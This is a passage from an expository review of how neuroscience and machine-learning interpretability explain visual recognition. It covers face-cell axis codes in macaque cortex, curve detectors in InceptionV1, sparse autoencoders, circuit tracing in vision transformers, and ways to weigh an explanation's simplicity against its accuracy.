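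Higgins, Chang and colleagues looked for dimensions that a network could learn without labels and that people could name (*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, 2021). They trained a β-VAE, which compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty of strength β pushes the numbers to vary independently. One such network, trained on 2,100 photographs of faces, learned 11 dimensions, which seemed to include age, gender and smiling. When 300 people chose labels for these dimensions from a list, an average of 32 per cent agreed on the label for a dimension, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance.

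The team compared these dimensions with recordings from 159 AM cells. Single β-VAE units matched single neurons better than the units of any other model did, including the 50 hand-designed dimensions. The researchers also reconstructed new faces from 12 neurons, each chosen because it matched one unit of the network.

A match between one neuron and one nameable feature is easier to understand than a weighted sum of 50 dimensions, but it captures less. Only about 10 per cent of the neurons had a single unit that explained more than half of what the 50 dimensions explained together. Higgins and colleagues say that their few dimensions can't describe faces fully, which they attribute partly to the small set of photographs. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (2024) applied a similar network to human brain scans and notes that its dimensions also seem to miss fine details,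 such as the relative size and position of the eyes. The network replaces the hand-marked landmarks, but it still needs many weights to get from pixels to these dimensions, so the whole computation isn't short.

### A map for all objects

In 2020, Bao and colleagues extended the axis account from faces to objects in general. They described each image by the activity it produces in a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and reduced this activity to its main dimensions. The first two form a plane in which different kinds of object occupy different regions. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that the inferotemporal cortex contains a map of this plane, with the face patches in one quarter of it. On this account, a face cell is an ordinary cell whose preferred axis points towards faces.

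The object-space account covers far more of the cortex with the same one-line rule, but it needs AlexNet to supply the features. It may also apply to other species. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) used the same object-space plane to describe cells in tree shrews and found that some preferred faces and others preferred different regions of the plane.

If face cells use general features, their responses to other objects should predict how strongly they prefer faces. *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hundreds of objects. Cells in and around the face patches responded to non-face objects to varying degrees, and these responses predicted how much each cell preferred faces. Features from networks trained to classify objects accounted for this relationship, but colour and simple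 shape didn't.

The same group then used photographs of objects that people see as faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports that the cells preferred these images mainly because of local features, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, which didn't need to be arranged like a face. A model fitted only to images without real or illusory faces could predict this preference.

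These findings are hard to explain with 50 dimensions that describe only faces, since a belt has no position in that space. The dimensions also don't describe a face's surroundings. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) found that face cells also respond to the part of a scene where a body suggests a face should be, even when something else is there.

### The weights change

The general account predicts that a cell has one preferred axis for all objects, including faces. Shi and colleagues tested this by showing macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and calculating each cell's axis separately for the two sets. The axes for objects consistently pointed towards the region of faces, but the axes for faces pointed in many directions. A cell's axis for one set could not predict its responses to the other.

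If faces fill only a small region of object space, an axis fitted to them might fail for other objects even in a cell with a single axis. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on AlexNet's units, which have a single axis by construction. The units' face and object axes were correlated, so the analysis can detect a single axis when there is one.

Timing explained much of the disagreement. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned, and a cell fired more for faces with more of the features that set faces apart from objects. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed in less than 20 milliseconds, and 62 per cent of cells in the middle patch clearly reversed direction in the plane of the first two dimensions. These cells then fired less for faces with more of those features. The cells also became tuned to finer differences between faces.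 None of these changes happened for other objects.

Vinken and colleagues did not analyse how the tuning changes over time, so their result may largely describe the early response. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, which blends the two codes, although most of that window falls after the change. A weighted sum still works within each period, but a decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. So an accurate rule needs two sets of weights for each cell and some way of switching between them when the image is a face.

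Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. They could identify faces better from the later activity than from the early activity when they used responses from many cells, but the early activity was better when they used only a few. Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, says in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) that the change could also reflect conscious experience or how the brain organises what it sees.

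The cause of the switch is also uncertain. It happens later in AM than in the middle patch, so feedback from AM can't trigger it in the middle patch. A simulated network in which cells inhibit one another can reverse its axes similarly, which suggests that local connections are responsible, but Tsao told The Transmitter that the team has no "clinching evidence". Familiarity further complicates the rule. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) notes that researchers had tested the axis code only with unfamiliar faces, and reports that familiar faces cause their own late change of axis.

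Illusory faces could help show what the switch depends on. In the 2026 recordings, the switch was weaker for illusory faces than for real ones. Tsao predicts that it will occur whenever an animal sees the object as a face, and her team hopes to test this by training macaques to report when they see a face.

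## Curve detectors in a trained image classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. One of its early layers contains ten kinds of unit that respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. Researchers can read every weight behind these units, whereas they can't see all the connections that feed a monkey's face cells. A group at OpenAI led by Chris Olah read the weights in 2020 and 2021, and then rebuilt the units by hand.

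Curve detectors can be explained in a few sentences. The network combines edge filters into detectors of lines and simple curves, then combines those into the full curve detectors. The weights follow the same pattern for every orientation, rotated to match. However, detecting curves is a small part of recognising a photograph, and no explanation of the rest of the network has passed a comparable test.

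### What the units respond to

The ten curve detectors are in a layer called 3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that fires most for a curve at its preferred orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away. It responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and texture have little effect on it. Training rewards the network only for choosing the right category, not for finding curves.

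The researchers used feature visualisation to find what each unit responds to most strongly. This method generates images that excite the unit, much like the synthetic images for V4 neurons. For the curve detectors, the images always showed curves, even when the procedure also rewarded variety. But a unit might also respond, less strongly, to something else, so the researchers needed other evidence.

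Next, to study how one detector responds to photographs, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the detector had responded to each. Clear curves produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat, interrupted or slightly rotated produced weaker ones. Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation inhibited the detector most.

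This evidence is less clear across all the images. The unit fires at only 11 per cent of positions, and strong responses are extremely rare. Most patches that count as curves probably produce a weak response or none, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They therefore weighted each level of response by its size and frequency. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output. The researchers think the remaining 45 per cent comes from labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. Closer inspection revealed faint curves in many of the patches, though not necessarily all.

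The researchers used drawings for a more controlled test. Some simple curves raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing their colour or filling them in made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to check whether the detector responds to any shape with the right orientation. An angle excited the detector when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and more when both did. Rounding off the corner increased the response further.

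In the same drawings, changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. "This unit detects curves" is therefore a good summary of its behaviour, but it isn't enough to predict the unit's response to every curve.

Nobody had predicted that the units would also prefer short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons. The preference may arise because many curves in photographs have such lines, such as wheel spokes or the marks around a clock face, or it may just be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. They also mention a V4 neuron in a macaque whose preferred image was a circle with lines sticking out.

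### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors over five layers. The first contains Gabor filters like those in the classical account of V1. Their outputs combine to form rough line detectors, which in turn form better line detectors and early curve detectors. Layer 3b combines both into the ten curve detectors.

A long curve consists of short pieces, each running in a slightly different direction. At each position, a curve detector has positive weights for pieces that run in the direction of its preferred curve and negative weights for pieces of the opposite curve, which is the same shape turned upside down. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to the opposite curve, but those in 3b do not, presumably because of these negative weights.

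A much simplified detector for an arch, the shape ∩, shows how this works. Its total depends on the direction of the line in three places. On the left, a rising line adds 1 and a falling line subtracts 1. In the middle, a flat line adds 1. On the right, a falling line adds 1 and a rising line subtracts 1. The detector then subtracts 0.5 from the total and sets negative results to zero.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
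|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Angle pointing up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The invented unit responds most strongly to the arch, less to an angle, and only weakly to a straight line in the right direction. The real detectors do the same. Their responses to angles and edges follow from the way the unit adds up its pieces, so they need no separate explanation.

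The other nine detectors need little further explanation. Write w for the weight that connects an input unit preferring the angle α to a curve detector preferring the angle β, and p for the place in the filter where the input unit sits. Then, approximately,

w(α, β, p) = g(α − β, p turned back by β),

where g is one pattern for the whole family. If the input, the detector and the place all turn by the same angle, the weight stays the same. With ten orientations of input and ten detectors there are 100 small grids of weights, but only ten that differ by more than a rotation. The equation for the fly's compass is economical in the same way. In the network the symmetry can't be exact, since a small square grid doesn't rotate neatly, and training never imposed it.

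### Setting the weights by hand

If this explanation is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it without any training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tried this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They wrote a short program that sets the weights of hundreds of units across five layers of an empty network. The hand-built units responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations.

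The circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, according to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems about the inner workings of neural networks. Nanda writes that inserting the hand-coded units into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no percentage, and warns that he works on language models and may have made errors about image models. The hand-coded units handled colours and textures less well than the trained ones. Nanda lists as an open problem how much of the performance a hand-coded version could recover, with or without colour.

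A percentage would need a suitable baseline, such as the network's accuracy without curve detectors. Suppose a classifier labels 70 per cent of images correctly, 68 per cent without its curve detectors, and 69.5 per cent with hand-made replacements. The replacements recover three quarters of the accuracy lost by removing the originals. It would be true but misleading to say that the network retains 99 per cent of its accuracy with the replacements, since it retains 97 per cent with no curve detectors.

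Even without an exact figure, a working replacement is stronger evidence than a picture of what a unit responds to most strongly, because such pictures can mislead. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues added small circuits to networks so that a unit behaved normally with photographs while feature visualisation produced an arbitrary picture unrelated to that behaviour. This is possible because feature visualisation searches among images very unlike photographs, and a unit can behave differently with those images. The researchers also found that unmodified networks process visualisations very differently from photographs.

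Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, and the evidence from photographs and drawn curves doesn't depend on feature visualisation. But *Curve Detectors* relies on feature visualisation for its claim that the units respond to curves themselves rather than something that usually accompanies them. Its method for finding faint curves in the mislabelled patches also uses feature visualisation.

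The hand-made network avoids this problem because its weights come from the explanation. If the explanation had left out an essential step, the artificial units would have failed to detect curves. Putting them into the full network is an even harder test, because the later layers may use the original units for something the researchers never noticed, and a replacement without that function would recover less of the performance. Olah calls writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems" in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical analysis, also takes the match between the two sets of units as evidence that the researchers had divided the mechanism into the right parts.

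Two different mechanisms can give the same responses to drawn curves, so the match alone doesn't prove that the trained network works in the same way. The evidence is stronger when combined with the trained weights, which anyone can compare with the explanation. The weaker results with colour and texture suggest that some of the 50,000 trained weights have functions that the short explanation doesn't mention.

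Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that someone might find a language for describing trained networks that would let a person write a recogniser directly. Lines and rotations seem to be such a language for curves. The circuit has many parameters, but a person can state the rule for setting them in a few sentences.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Curve detectors were a favourable case for explanation because each seems to have one function. Many other units in InceptionV1 are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Explaining these units from their input weights, as was done for the curve detectors, is harder because the weights mix several patterns.

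The usual explanation is superposition. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that set out the group's approach, defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, or a particular combination of units. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the combinations overlap and few features occur at once.

For example, four units can form six different pairs, so a layer could use each pair for one feature. Units 1 and 2 together might stand for a curve, units 1 and 3 for fur, and units 1 and 4 for a car window. Unit 1 then responds to three unrelated things, but the layer as a whole is unambiguous as long as only one feature is present. If all four units are active, the features could be the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3. Superposition therefore works only when features rarely occur together, which is plausible for features like curves that are absent from most places in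 an image.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small extra network that learns a list of directions dᵢ and describes the activity x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Training reduces the error of this description and penalises large values of f, so that only a few features are active at a time. In the example with four units, a successful autoencoder would learn six directions and describe the activity of units 1 and 2 with the single feature "curve".

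In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. The ten known curve detectors leave gaps at certain orientations that no unit prefers. For layer 3b, the autoencoder had eight features for every unit in the part of the layer it covered. Some of these features closely matched the known detectors, and others preferred the missing orientations. The network had apparently been representing those curves through combinations of units that nobody had examined.

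Another unit in 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method. In two more autoencoders with stronger penalties, the third feature became weaker and the two curve detectors became stronger as the penalty increased, which supported this suspicion.

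These are selected examples, and Gorton doesn't claim to show how common they are. The autoencoders for 3b also covered only the branch of the layer with 5 by 5 filters, where most curve detectors are. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that features spread across branches more than Gorton had expected. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights on that branch. An analysis of one branch can therefore miss features, and the boundaries in the network's design don't always match those of its features.

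The number of curve detectors may depend on the method used to find them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that the known units all read from one continuous family of activity patterns, which they call a curve manifold. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes each feature as a single direction, so it has to split a continuous family into separate features. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks, keeping the number of active blocks small but letting activity vary freely within each block.

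Two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the layer stores a curve's orientation θ as cos θ and sin θ. A detector that prefers the orientation θⱼ could then compute

cos θⱼ cos θ + sin θⱼ sin θ = cos(θ − θⱼ),

subtract a constant, and set negative results to zero. This gives a single bump of activity around the preferred orientation. Ten detectors, or twenty, would be ten or twenty weighted sums of the same two numbers, and a gap between detectors would not be a gap in what the layer represents. The real manifold also contains faster waves, such as cos 2θ, so it needs more than two numbers.

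Fel and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data made by adding together shapes such as circles and spheres, so they knew the right answer. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance that each shape contributed, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method was likely to do well because the data matched its assumptions. Still, if the same description fits InceptionV1, a person needs to keep track of only one part with an adjustable angle instead of a growing list of detectors. The description covers only what the layer represents, and the explanation of how the weights produce a curve detector still comes from the earlier work.

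### How much of the skill this explains

The circuit contains less than 1 per cent of InceptionV1's 6 to 7 million parameters. The ten curve detectors are a small fraction of the 480 kinds of unit in 3b, and seven more groups of layers follow before the network outputs a category. In the next layer, 4a, the researchers found units that look like curve detectors but are better described by the objects they respond to. One responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

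The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They say this overstates the difficulty, because they understood the basics at first glance and spent the rest of the time on checks and details. For families like this one, symmetry also means one good explanation covers many units. It's less clear whether later layers have such symmetries. A network might have matching detectors for dogs facing left and right, but rotating a dog detector doesn't produce a teapot detector.

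A different approach is to design a classifier whose overall method is simple, instead of taking a trained one apart. Brendel and Bethge did this in 2019 with networks called BagNets. A BagNet looks at many small overlapping patches of an image, works out how much evidence each patch gives for each category, and averages the evidence. In symbols, the score for category c is

s(c) = (1/N) Σ e(c, patch),

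where N is the number of patches and e is the evidence from one of them. The category with the highest score wins. This is a short account of a whole classification, and it lets anyone see which patches produced the answer. A patch with a fish's fin may add to the score for one kind of fish, while a patch of water adds a little to many kinds.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right label among its top five choices for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50, which scores about 93 per cent, so restricting the network to small patches and a simple average lowers its accuracy by around five percentage points.

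The simple average also has a drawback that the score doesn't reflect. A BagNet ignores where the patches are, so it can use the arrangement of an animal's head, body and legs only where parts of that arrangement fit within one patch. Rearranging the patches wouldn't change its answer, though a person would notice at once that something was wrong with the animal.

The formula also doesn't explain how a BagNet turns a patch into evidence. A deep network with millions of weights does this, and explaining it would mean finding edges, textures and curves inside the network, as in InceptionV1. The formula therefore gives a short explanation of only the last step, while the curve circuit explains some early detectors but not how their outputs lead to a label.

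Brendel and Bethge also found that ordinary classifiers resemble BagNets in some ways, including which images they get wrong and how weakly different parts of an image interact. This suggests that ordinary networks may also rely heavily on adding up local evidence. It doesn't rule out other methods, and the five points that a BagNet loses may depend on relations between distant parts of the image.

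### Tracing a decision through a vision transformer

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each. Every layer reads these lists, known together as the residual stream, and adds its results to them. Some steps process each patch separately, while a step called attention moves information between patches.

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of three models, and people described about 6,600 of them. In the second layer of one model, the study found curve features that each respond most strongly to one angle and together cover all angles. It also traced a circuit from line features to curve features. The presence of curve detectors in two such different designs suggests that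 they are useful for recognising images in general.

Other features are specific to transformers. One early feature responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner falls within a single patch. Others respond to particular positions in the image. Features in later layers respond to more meaningful things, such as the foreheads of different animals. In every layer, people who weren't told whether they were looking at a feature or a single unit found the features easier to interpret, although those in the middle layers were often hard to describe.

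The study then linked features across layers to explain particular decisions. It starts with the last layer, chooses the features that contribute most to the score for one category, and works backwards to the features that most influence those. To estimate the influence of a feature u on the score m through a later feature d, it multiplies three quantities:

(effect of d on m) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′).

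The effects measure what a small change would do, and u′ is the feature's median value across images. The result is a diagram of features spanning the whole network for one image and one category.

To test a diagram, the researchers compare the category's score using only the diagram's features with its score in the full model. On this scale, 0 means no better than an empty diagram and 100 per cent means the full model's score. For 1,500 ImageNet images, an ordinary classifier scored 94.1 per cent, averaged over diagrams of different sizes, compared with 30.2 per cent for random features. Two other transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, reached 85.1 and 82.3 per cent.

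This comes closer to explaining a whole classification than the curve circuit does, because it follows a decision through all the layers to the label. The high score shows that these features are sufficient for the decision, but it doesn't explain how each one arises. The diagram bypasses the attention step, so it doesn't show how information gets from one patch to another. It also averages each feature over all patches, which removes most information about where things are. A car with a wheel under it and a car with a wheel on its roof could produce similar diagrams, even if the model treats them differently.

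The features aren't a complete description of the activity either. The researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and their model includes an error term for the remainder. The links are also weaker evidence than the overall score. When the researchers removed features in one layer, the activity of the diagram's later features fell by 54.5 per cent on average, but it also fell by 35.6 per cent for diagrams of randomly chosen features.

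Each diagram also applies to only one decision. Knowing that a forehead feature raised the score for a dog in one photograph doesn't give a person a rule for recognising dogs in others. The researchers did use the diagrams to find and remove misleading associations in classifiers. In these tests, though, they kept or removed features that the model had already learned, whereas the curve researchers produced features from a written explanation.

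The block method of Fel and colleagues has also found continuous families of patterns in DINOv3, another vision transformer, including families for lighting and shadows. These families could replace many separate features in a diagram with a few adjustable ones. But they describe what the model represents without tracing how it reaches a label, so neither study explains a whole classification from pixels to label the way the hand-set weights explain a curve detector.

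## What simplicity costs in accuracy and how to measure it

The compact models of V4 neurons are 5,000 times smaller than the model that Cowley and colleagues compressed, and they predict almost as well. Other short accounts lose far more accuracy. In mouse V1, the classical account predicts less than a third as much of the explainable variance as a network does. To decide whether a short account's simplicity justifies its errors, researchers need to measure size and error on the same scale.

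### Counting in bits

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to state it. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

These measures can give conflicting results. Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder that describes a network's activity with few features at a time. A longer list of specialised features can lower that number, but each feature then takes more bits to specify. Picking one from a list of a thousand takes about 10 bits, while picking one from a million takes about 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring in bits instead gave researchers a principled way to choose the length of the list and stopped features from splitting needlessly.

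Description length also counts the errors. Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague a long table of a neuron's responses. She can send every response, or she can send a model first and then only the corrections to its predictions. The second message has the length

bits to state the model + bits to state its errors.

A better model shortens the second part, but a bigger model lengthens the first. The best model by this measure has the smallest total length.

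If responses follow a bell curve with variance V, stating one of them takes ½ log₂ V bits plus a constant that depends on the precision. A model that explains a share R² of the variance leaves errors with variance (1 − R²)V. It therefore saves

½ log₂(1/(1 − R²))

bits per response. Cowley and colleagues did not calculate description lengths, so the table below is an original illustration based on their figures. Their noise-corrected scores were 0.55 for the compact models and 0.60 for the large one. The table charges one bit per parameter, which is cheap, since computers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

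| Choice | Added parameters | Bits saved per response | Responses needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact model instead of none | 12,000 | 0.576 | About 21,000 |
| Large model instead of none | 60 million | 0.661 | About 91 million |
| Large model instead of compact model | About 60 million | 0.085 | About 700 million |

At one image per second, recording 700 million responses from a neuron would take more than 22 years. Even with the compact model, a session of 2,000 images would save only about 1,150 bits for one neuron, less than a tenth of the bits needed to describe the model. This fits the finding that a small network learned almost nothing when the researchers trained it on the recordings alone.

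The calculation leaves out noise, because its scores describe only the predictable part of a response. The colleague needs the actual responses, noise included. If half the variance were noise, the raw scores would be 0.275 for the compact model and 0.30 for the large one. The large model would then save only 0.025 bits more per response, and it would take about 2.4 billion responses for those savings to offset the extra bits needed to describe it.

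A more important simplification favours the compact models, because the large model covers many neurons at once and each compact model covers only one. Five thousand compact models together have 60 million parameters, as many as the large model. For an area with more neurons than that, the large model could be both shorter and more accurate, if we ignore the weights that connect it to each neuron. If the compact models shared their early filters, they could again be the shorter description.

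Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge, so the answer also depends on what the colleague already has. A colleague who has ResNet50, which supplies the large model's first stage, needs only the bits that describe the rest of the model.

Which of the two V4 models is better by description length therefore depends mainly on how many neurons and responses a model has to cover.

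### Explanations as proofs

An explanation can be short and sound right without matching what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations by turning them into mathematical proofs. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The length of the proof measures how simple the explanation is, and the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy measures how much the explanation misses.

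The researchers trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention step and no other processing layers, and each started from different random weights. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of sequences.

The networks all work in much the same way. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by 1. If the numbers are 20, 30, 31 and 33, the 33 gets about 90 per cent of the attention, so it contributes most to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of sequences.

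Each proof combines an argument that holds for any weights with a calculation on the weights of one network. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in its calculation.

The longest proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million, and counts the correct answers. A shorter proof uses the way attention averages the contributions of the four numbers. Because of this averaging, roughly speaking, a network that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle mixtures of them. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves about 64³, or 262,000, combinations to consider, apart from differences in order and repetition.

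The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The calculation can therefore group many combinations and assume the worst case in each group.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
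| Best of the shortest group | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third shortens the proof much less and loses another 25 points.

Understanding the network improved the guarantee even when it didn't shorten the proof. Adding the worst cases of a sum's parts can overestimate the worst case of the sum, because those cases may require the same input number to have two different values. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the network barely vary with which numbers, and they used this to reduce the overestimate. Without that step, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9 per cent accuracy.

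Across the 102 proof strategies tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. This supports using the guarantee to measure how faithful an explanation is, although the relationship between fit and guarantee was fairly loose.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that looks like noise. Replacing a group of weights with a simple approximation leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. If ten steps could each inflate a quantity by 10 per cent, the worst case is a 159 per cent increase, whereas random errors would mostly cancel and typically change the quantity by closer to 30 per cent. In the trained networks, approximating each of four matrices separately gave an error limit so far above the real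 error that the guarantee was worthless.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. A network with random weights can also keep errors from building up, without any identifiable design. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence against an explanation. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time, and "attend to the largest number and copy it" describes them well, yet the shortest proofs could guarantee only 70 per cent accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs above the other methods they compare, partly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, but they note that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way. Jaburi had contributed text for one of the proofs.

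### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also make a network simple during training and measure what it loses. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They set most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

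The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then chose 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's error below a fixed level, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average. They measured the circuit's size by the number of connections left.

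When sparse and ordinary models were equally good at predicting code overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuits were also necessary, since removing only a circuit's few units severely damaged performance on the task.

When the researchers fixed a model's total size and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits shrank, but it got worse at predicting code. When they instead made the model larger without adding nonzero weights, its circuits shrank and it predicted code better. So how much accuracy is lost for a simpler model depends on the model's total size.

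Describing the larger model requires specifying the position of each nonzero weight, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight, where N is the number of possible positions. That is about 20 bits for a million positions and 30 for a billion. A circuit diagram doesn't show these bits because it leaves out the positions where the weight is zero.

One circuit that closes strings with the matching quotation mark is small enough to explain completely, with 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second.

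Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 symbols gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list is 20 symbols long, the average is 0.1, so the model wrongly writes only one. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, where the model writes two closing brackets when only one is needed.

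Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because nobody had used those errors to find the explanation. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar skill.

The three circuits studied by hand were chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Finding a circuit without knowing the task would be harder. The main units for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. For counting brackets, the units in the main account have 283 connections, and other units that it leaves out have another 1,217.

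The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable systems. The researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that editing a readable unit in the sparse model changes the ordinary model too. When they switched the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

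### Prediction as the first requirement

None of these measures sets a standard for how accurate an explanation of a brain should be. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should resemble an animal's brain as closely as another animal's brain does, in both behaviour and internal activity. A score of 0.55 for a model would be nearly as good as possible if other animals' neurons scored 0.6, but mediocre if they scored 0.95.

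Feather and colleagues want mechanistic explanations to meet the same standard. Their best argument is that researchers who began with features they could interpret kept building models that predicted poorly, such as Gabor filters for V1, shape-based models for V4, and models of the entorhinal cortex that contained only grid cells. They think it is easier to find a network that predicts well and then look for an explanation inside it, where every part is visible. They also argue that a mechanism found in one individual should appear in others, since otherwise it may be an accident.

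In their work on grid cells, Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks scored well on entorhinal recordings largely because their activity was varied, whether or not their mechanism was right. Feather and colleagues answer that a simple recurrent network predicts the same cells well, though its activity is much less varied, and that different ways of scoring models mostly give consistent results. Feather's co-author Aran Nayebi led the study that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised.

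The standard also becomes easier to meet when data are scarce, because a model passes if the test finds no significant difference between it and an animal. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting more data. They report that models already reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals on some common tests of object-recognition areas, but fall far short in part of the monkey's frontal cortex.

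Many short explanations are deliberately partial, which makes their accuracy harder to measure. The account of the V4 dot detector would poorly predict everything the neuron does, even if it were exactly right about dots. A fair benchmark would have to test an explanation only on the responses it is meant to explain.

Passing the test does not supply an explanation either. In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) say that a network is an important milestone if it predicts brain activity as well as noise and individual differences allow, but that researchers must still analyse it because they may not understand how it works.

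### Different models for different purposes

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, treat prediction and explanation as separate goals. A statistical model only needs to map inputs to the right outputs, while a mechanistic model should also show which causes produce the behaviour. A mechanistic model helps understanding most if it has few parameters and parts with identifiable functions. A deep network suits a researcher who needs accurate predictions, but a simple model that predicts less may be better for understanding a process.

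Some researchers worry that ranking all models by one score discourages new ideas, which often start out with worse scores. This is a good reason to keep simple models in use. But people could also use it to excuse a simple model from any test, unless they say in advance which predictions the model has to get right. For instance, the old equation for angle tuning in V1 was adequate for single neurons but not for the whole population.

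Wichmann and Geirhos wrote in 2023 that neural networks were still only statistical models of vision, because the methods for explaining them were too immature. The compact V4 models have since weakened that judgement for single neurons, but Wichmann and Geirhos were writing about how people recognise objects, and nobody has a comparably short account of that.

### The network as the explanation

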